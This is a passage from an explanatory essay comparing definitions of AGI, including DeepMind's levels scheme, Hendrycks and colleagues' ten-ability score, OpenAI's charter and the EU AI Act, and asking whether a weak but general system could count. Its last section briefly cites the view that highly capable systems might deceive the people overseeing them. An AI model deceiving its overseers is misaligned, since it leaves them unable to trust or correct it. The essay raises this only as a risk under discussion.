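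Their comparison is a good reason not to dismiss a system because of one absurd mistake, but it doesn't show that the system is even. Its failures may follow its own order of difficulty, as a calculator's do, but we would need to measure that difficulty before seeing which questions it gets wrong. Otherwise, we could call every question it fails "hard for machines", and every system would count as even.

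*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) rates questions on 18 scales, most of which describe what a question requires, such as different kinds of knowledge and reasoning. The researchers applied the scales to 63 tasks and estimated how much of each requirement 15 language models could handle. These estimates helped them predict how models would do on new questions. Some failures that seem random could occur because a question that looks easy overall is demanding on one of the scales.

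The most capable models are not weak generalists. They do far better than a typical adult on many exams but sometimes fail at easy things. This unevenness makes them closer to Schneider's savant systems, though with a much wider range than any chess program. Apes, Gato and small language models are better candidates. The case for general learning is strongest for apes, but the evidence of breadth is clearer for Gato and the small language models because researchers have scored them on so many tasks.

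## What the distinction does to definitions of AGI

The imagined assistant that books appointments and sorts receipts would be an AGI under some definitions, because they describe only a range of abilities. Other definitions exclude it because they also set a standard of performance, sometimes one that most people wouldn't meet.

### Grading performance and generality separately

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI*, come close to giving weak generalists an official name. These researchers, mostly from Google DeepMind, classify each AI system as narrow or general and grade its performance separately. The examples are their own, from 2023:

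| Level | Standard of performance | Narrow example | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | SHRDLU, an early program with simple rules | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None |
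| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold | None |

A system's overall level is the level it reaches on most tasks. The chatbots of September 2023 were Competent at short essays and simple programming, but only Emerging at most other tasks, including maths and getting facts right.

"Emerging AGI" allows for a weak generalist, but not a very weak one. An unskilled person can't speak any Finnish, so a program that knows ten words of it already does better. But unskilled people can follow a conversation and see that a cup is about to fall off a table. The standard is therefore close to zero for specialist skills and fairly high for everyday ones. A machine with the abilities of a six-year-old would fall below that standard on many everyday tasks. Level 0 doesn't fit it either, because that level is for things that aren't AI at all, such as calculator software, so the weakest generalists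 have no level.

The word "emerging" is also ambiguous. An Emerging AGI could already be an AGI, as a junior doctor is already a doctor, or it could be on the way to becoming one, like a trainee pilot who may not be a pilot yet. Morris and colleagues introduce AGI as AI that is at least as capable as a human at most tasks, which suggests the second reading. They also say Competent AGI is the level that best fits most earlier definitions.

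*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a later Google DeepMind paper, proposes replacing the single grade with a profile of ten abilities: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving, and social cognition. For each ability, testers would work out what percentage of people the system outperforms. The comparison group is a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school, whereas the higher levels in the 2023 scheme compare a system only with people who have the relevant skill.

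A profile can clearly show a weak generalist, such as a system at the 10th percentile on all ten abilities. Burnell and colleagues don't give such a system a name, and they want AGI to be both highly general and highly capable. They say a system that beats the median person on every ability would probably do well in many real situations.

Most people in the comparison group would fail a requirement to beat the group's median on all ten abilities. If the abilities were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would meet it. If they followed normal distributions and every pair had a correlation of 0.5, one in eleven would.

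### Adding up ten abilities

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define it as AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Versatility is a matter of range and proficiency a matter of performance, so AGI requires both. The tests follow the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which divides human intelligence into broad abilities and many narrower ones. Each of ten broad abilities is worth 10% of the total:

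| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Maths | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing and speech | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

Under this definition, only a score of 100% counts as AGI, so a weak AGI is impossible. A lower total doesn't show whether a system is weak or narrow. GPT-4 scored 27%, but so would a system that earned 2.7 percentage points from each of the ten abilities. The effective number of abilities contributing to the score, calculated as we did for tasks, is about 5 for GPT-4, 7.7 for GPT-5 and 10 for the even system.

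Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights. A system that gets 90% of the marks for speed earns nine points towards AGI even if it can't store any new memories. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) also proposes an alternative to simple averaging. One alternative is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root. But a single zero makes the result zero, so GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both score zero, as would a system with no abilities at all.

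Hendrycks and colleagues accept that the total can be misleading. They say a system with 90% overall but no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing all ten scores. The choice of weights affects only partial scores, though, because a system needs full marks on everything to reach 100%.

A score of 100% is also higher than most well-educated adults would get. Hendrycks and colleagues say it represents a highly proficient person who has mastered every area tested. Those areas include rhythm and musical judgement, so a tone-deaf professor would score lower.

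The slowed human mind would fail this definition too, because it would lose the marks for speed. Burnell and colleagues measure speed separately from their ten abilities, partly because it depends on hardware. If testers gave the slowed mind enough time, it could match an ordinary person on every part of their profile.

### Work, learning and range

According to METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A general system that performs poorly could not meet this definition. Morris and colleagues think it best fits Exceptional AGI, their fourth level.

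The charter requires less range. A system could meet its definition by outperforming people in jobs that account for 60% of the economy, yet be hopeless at the other jobs and at things people rarely pay for, such as comforting a friend. Morris and colleagues make a similar point about artistic creativity and emotional intelligence, which may lack a clear economic value.

Ben Goertzel holds almost the opposite view. Chilson and Schwitzgebel report that he considers AGI an abstract idea that isn't tied to any particular human characteristics. He thinks researchers focus on "human-level AGI" because it gives them a more concrete target. The phrase would be redundant if every AGI were human-level.

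The book that Goertzel edited with Cassio Pennachin also sets no human standard for AGI, although they planned it as a book about human-level machines. Burnell and colleagues quote its description of AGI as a system that has a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control, can solve various complex problems in various contexts, and can learn to solve problems that it didn't know about when it was created. The word "complex" excludes the weakest systems, but a mediocre one could qualify.

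Murray Shanahan, in *The Technological Singularity* (2015), describes AGI as AI that isn't specialised for particular tasks but can learn to perform as broad a range of them as a human can. He uses people as the standard for breadth but doesn't say how quickly or how well the system has to learn. A slow learner could therefore be an AGI by this description, as it could on Chollet's view that generality comes in degrees.

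Susan Schneider uses "strict AGI" for AI whose behaviour on ordinary cognitive tasks is indistinguishable from a normal human's. This excludes machines that perform better than humans as well as those that perform worse. Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote her remark that chatbots would have to be "dumbed down" to qualify, even if developers fixed all their weaknesses. Schneider accepts that "general intelligence" has other meanings. She uses this one to warn that superintelligence might arrive without humanlike AI first, so people who wait for humanlike AI as a sign could be caught off guard.

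Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, treat generality as a matter of degree. Their scale has five levels above zero:

- G.1: mastery of one task, such as a single game
- G.2: mastery of closely related tasks, such as board games
- G.3: success in several different domains, such as language and logic
- G.4: success in most domains of human thought
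- G.5: the ability to fulfil every human cognitive task

The scale seems to measure only range, but "mastery" and "success" also imply some standard of performance, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't specify. They also rate AI agents on autonomy, the complexity of their goals, and efficacy. Efficacy is how much an agent can affect its surroundings, so a program that runs a power station badly could still have high efficacy. None of the four scales measures how well an agent does its work. An agent that did every task at the level of a six-year-old would be at G.5 if doing a task badly counts as fulfilling it. If mastery means doing a task well, the agent doesn't fit anywhere on the scale, because it has some ability but hasn't mastered anything.

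| Definition | Does it allow a weak AGI? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Yes, but none weaker than an unskilled human | They grade performance separately |
| Burnell and colleagues | It can describe one but doesn't name it | They compare each ability with people's |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | No | AGI requires full marks on every ability |
| OpenAI's charter | No | AGI must outperform humans |
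| Goertzel | Yes | He doesn't tie AGI to human traits |
| Shanahan | Yes | He sets no speed or standard for learning |
| Schneider's strict AGI | No | It must behave like a normal human |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Unclear | It depends on what "mastery" means |

### Three ways to use the word

One policy is to use "AGI" for generality alone and state the level of performance separately. This fits the one thing that users of the term have in common. According to *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), accounts that prefer "AGI" to "human-level intelligence" widely agree that generality is important, whereas Nick Bostrom denies that human-level intelligence has to be general. The policy also gives us a name for weak generalists, since we could call one system an AGI at the level of an unskilled adult and another an AGI at the level of an expert.

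This policy can't remove performance completely, because even breadth requires some minimum level of performance. We would also have to say whether we meant breadth, evenness or learning capacity, and how much of it a system needs. The practical problem may be worse, because most people understand "AGI" to mean human-level AI. A company could announce that it had built AGI and put the words "at the level of an unskilled adult" in a footnote.

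Another policy is to require human-level performance in the definition of AGI. Most people have used the term this way since Gubrud, and it reserves the word for machines that could replace people in a wide range of work, which is what many people want to know about. But the human standard could be the median of skilled adults, the median of everyone who finished secondary school, or mastery of ten areas, and a machine could meet one and fail the others. This policy also leaves weak generalists without a name, which makes it easy to lump them in with chess programs as "narrow".

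The third policy is to drop the term. Chilson and Schwitzgebel would give up the division into narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence. They argue that every intelligence is narrow in some ways and general in others, with no sharp break between the two. Saying which goals a system can achieve, and in which environments, would be more informative.

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, object mainly to AGI as a goal. They argue that the shared word makes people think they agree about what they are trying to build. They also describe a "generality debt", in which developers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for. They list eight things "general" can mean in machine learning, including a variety of tasks, a variety of data and success on tasks a system wasn't trained on. They want researchers to pursue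 several specific goals instead of AGI. Someone could follow this advice and still find "AGI" useful for describing a machine.

New terms may not be any clearer. Goldfeder and colleagues' "superhuman adaptable intelligence" depends on which tasks are important, and people disagree about that too. "AI agents" wouldn't help much, since *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found that this term has no standard definition either. Without the term "AGI", people would still need to compare the range of different systems.

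The first policy seems best for research because it loses the least information. The second can be just as clear if people say which humans and tasks they mean, but they often don't.

### Whether AGI already exists

In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers suggests testing whether a dispute is about a word by banning the word and seeing whether the two sides still disagree.

In 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that the leading language models were already AGIs. As Morris and colleagues summarise it, they held that generality is the key property of AGI and that these models had enough of it, because the models could discuss many topics, carry out many tasks, work in several languages and learn from a few examples. Morris and colleagues reply that a model isn't general enough if it can write programs and do maths but its results aren't reliably correct.

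Most of this disagreement disappears if we stop using the word "AGI". Both sides could accept that the models of 2023 attempted a very wide range of tasks and often made mistakes. They disagree about whether to call such a system an AGI. Under the first policy it could be an AGI with a low level of performance, under the second it isn't an AGI, and under the third no question remains.

A model that picks up a rule from examples in a conversation may lose it when the conversation ends. Hendrycks and colleagues gave both GPT-4 and GPT-5 zero for storing new long-term memories. They argue that developers hide this weakness by letting models read enormous amounts of text at once, and that this workaround will fail for tasks that build up over days or weeks. We can test that prediction without deciding whether to call the models AGI.

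Goldfeder and colleagues cite a 2026 comment in *Nature* by Chen and colleagues as another claim that AGI has arrived. They reply that language alone isn't enough for intelligence, and mention Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's test of going into an unfamiliar kitchen and making a cup of coffee. Whether a particular robot can do this is a question of fact, but whether an AGI must be able to do it depends on how AGI is defined. Neither Morris and colleagues nor Hendrycks and colleagues require physical skills.

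People can ask both kinds of question about a high score. Suppose a new model solved 60% of the ARC-AGI puzzles with standard software, and nearly all of them with software that its developer wrote to help it keep track of its work. Someone could consistently accept the higher score and deny that the model is an AGI, even though the test has "AGI" in its name, because an AGI might need to do much else besides pass the test.

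Both scores would be facts, but we would have to decide whether the extra software counts as part of the model. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing a whole system with its built-in tools, because that is what people will use. They admit this has an odd result, like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when someone hands them a calculator.

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, compares several kinds of definition by asking whether each supports the claim that current systems are AGIs because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, only a definition based on task performance did. Definitions based on levels of ability, psychological tests and efficient learning didn't, and an economic definition gave no answer without evidence that AI was replacing workers. These verdicts are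 one person's judgements, and the evidence is already out of date, but they show how the same systems can be AGIs under one definition and not under another.

A disagreement about the word "AGI" can still matter. An economist may want it to mean machines that could replace most workers, while a psychologist may want it to mean any mind that can learn a wide range of things. More test results wouldn't make them agree, because they want the word for different purposes.

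### Forecasts, contracts and laws

Two forecasters could agree on what AI will be able to do in every year of this century and still give AGI dates decades apart. One might mean by AGI a system that does most things as well as an unskilled adult, and the other a system that outperforms people at most paid work.

Small differences in wording can shift forecasts by decades. Aguilera Briones cites expert surveys in which the median date is 2047 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, but 2116 for full automation of labour. A machine that could do every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every job, so it is hard to see what fact about AI would explain the 69-year gap.

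Contracts need a definition that a court could apply. Hendrycks and colleagues mention a report that OpenAI and Microsoft considered defining AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. Accountants can measure profit, but it has little to do with generality; products without general intelligence, such as the iPhone, have also earned billions. A weak generalist could meet the definition if it was cheap and enough people bought it, while a much better system might miss it if competitors kept prices low. Defining AGI by ability instead would make the date of its arrival harder to establish. In a 2024 interview quoted by Scientific American, OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, said he no longer thought of AGI as a moment in time and that people would probably disagree about even the year it arrived.

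Aguilera Briones argues that we should also ask who wrote a definition, who profits from it, who decides whether a system meets it and who can change it. These questions are especially important if one party to a contract can declare that AGI has arrived.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 avoids the term "AGI". It regulates "general-purpose" models, which it defines as those that show "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. It places further duties on models that pose a systemic risk, and presumes that a model does so if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The Act therefore treats range and power separately and doesn't compare either with a human, which is close to the first policy.

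A law that applied only to human-level AGI could take effect too late. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that AI able to engineer a pandemic or attack a power grid could arrive before AGI does. Such a system might be useless at most other things.

### Keeping a general system weak

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues suggest that limiting a system's resources might make it safer, and the levels scheme gives this some support. Morris and colleagues expect the most extreme risks mainly at the Exceptional and Superhuman levels, where a system might deceive the people in charge of it. Below the Expert level, they expect most risks to come from what people do with AI. But weak systems also make more mistakes, which could be serious if someone used one to calculate doses of medicine.

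But a low overall level doesn't mean that every ability is low. Suppose a system does 95 out of 100 kinds of task about as well as an unskilled adult but is superhuman at the other five, which include designing poisons. It would still be an Emerging AGI, because its level depends on what it can do at most tasks. Morris and colleagues warn that a system could become very good at chemical engineering before becoming good at ethical reasoning. To make a general system safe by keeping it weak, developers would have to limit its most dangerous abilities, not just its average ability.

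A limited system may also not stay limited, since its owners can upgrade it. They might make it more capable without changing the model, by letting it take notes or running a thousand copies of it. If the model is public, anyone with enough computing power can do the same.

Limits can still be useful. A shop that uses a weak generalist to sort receipts has little reason to make it better at chemistry, and a fixed amount of memory in hardware is harder to change than a setting in a program. Developers can also limit what a system may do on its own. Morris and colleagues treat autonomy as a separate choice from capability, so people could use even a very capable AGI only as a tool or adviser. But that limit, too, lasts only as long as whoever controls the system wants to keep it.
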